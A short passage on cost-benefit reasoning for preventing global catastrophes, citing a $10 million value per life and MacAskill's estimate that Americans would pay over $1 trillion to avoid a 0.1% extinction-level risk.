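The case for preventing pandemics and nuclear war also does not depend on who settles the galaxies. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. MacAskill used this figure to calculate that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Some participants doubted that a figure meant for small risks could be applied to a catastrophe this large, but even a small fraction of $1 trillion would pay for a great deal of prevention.
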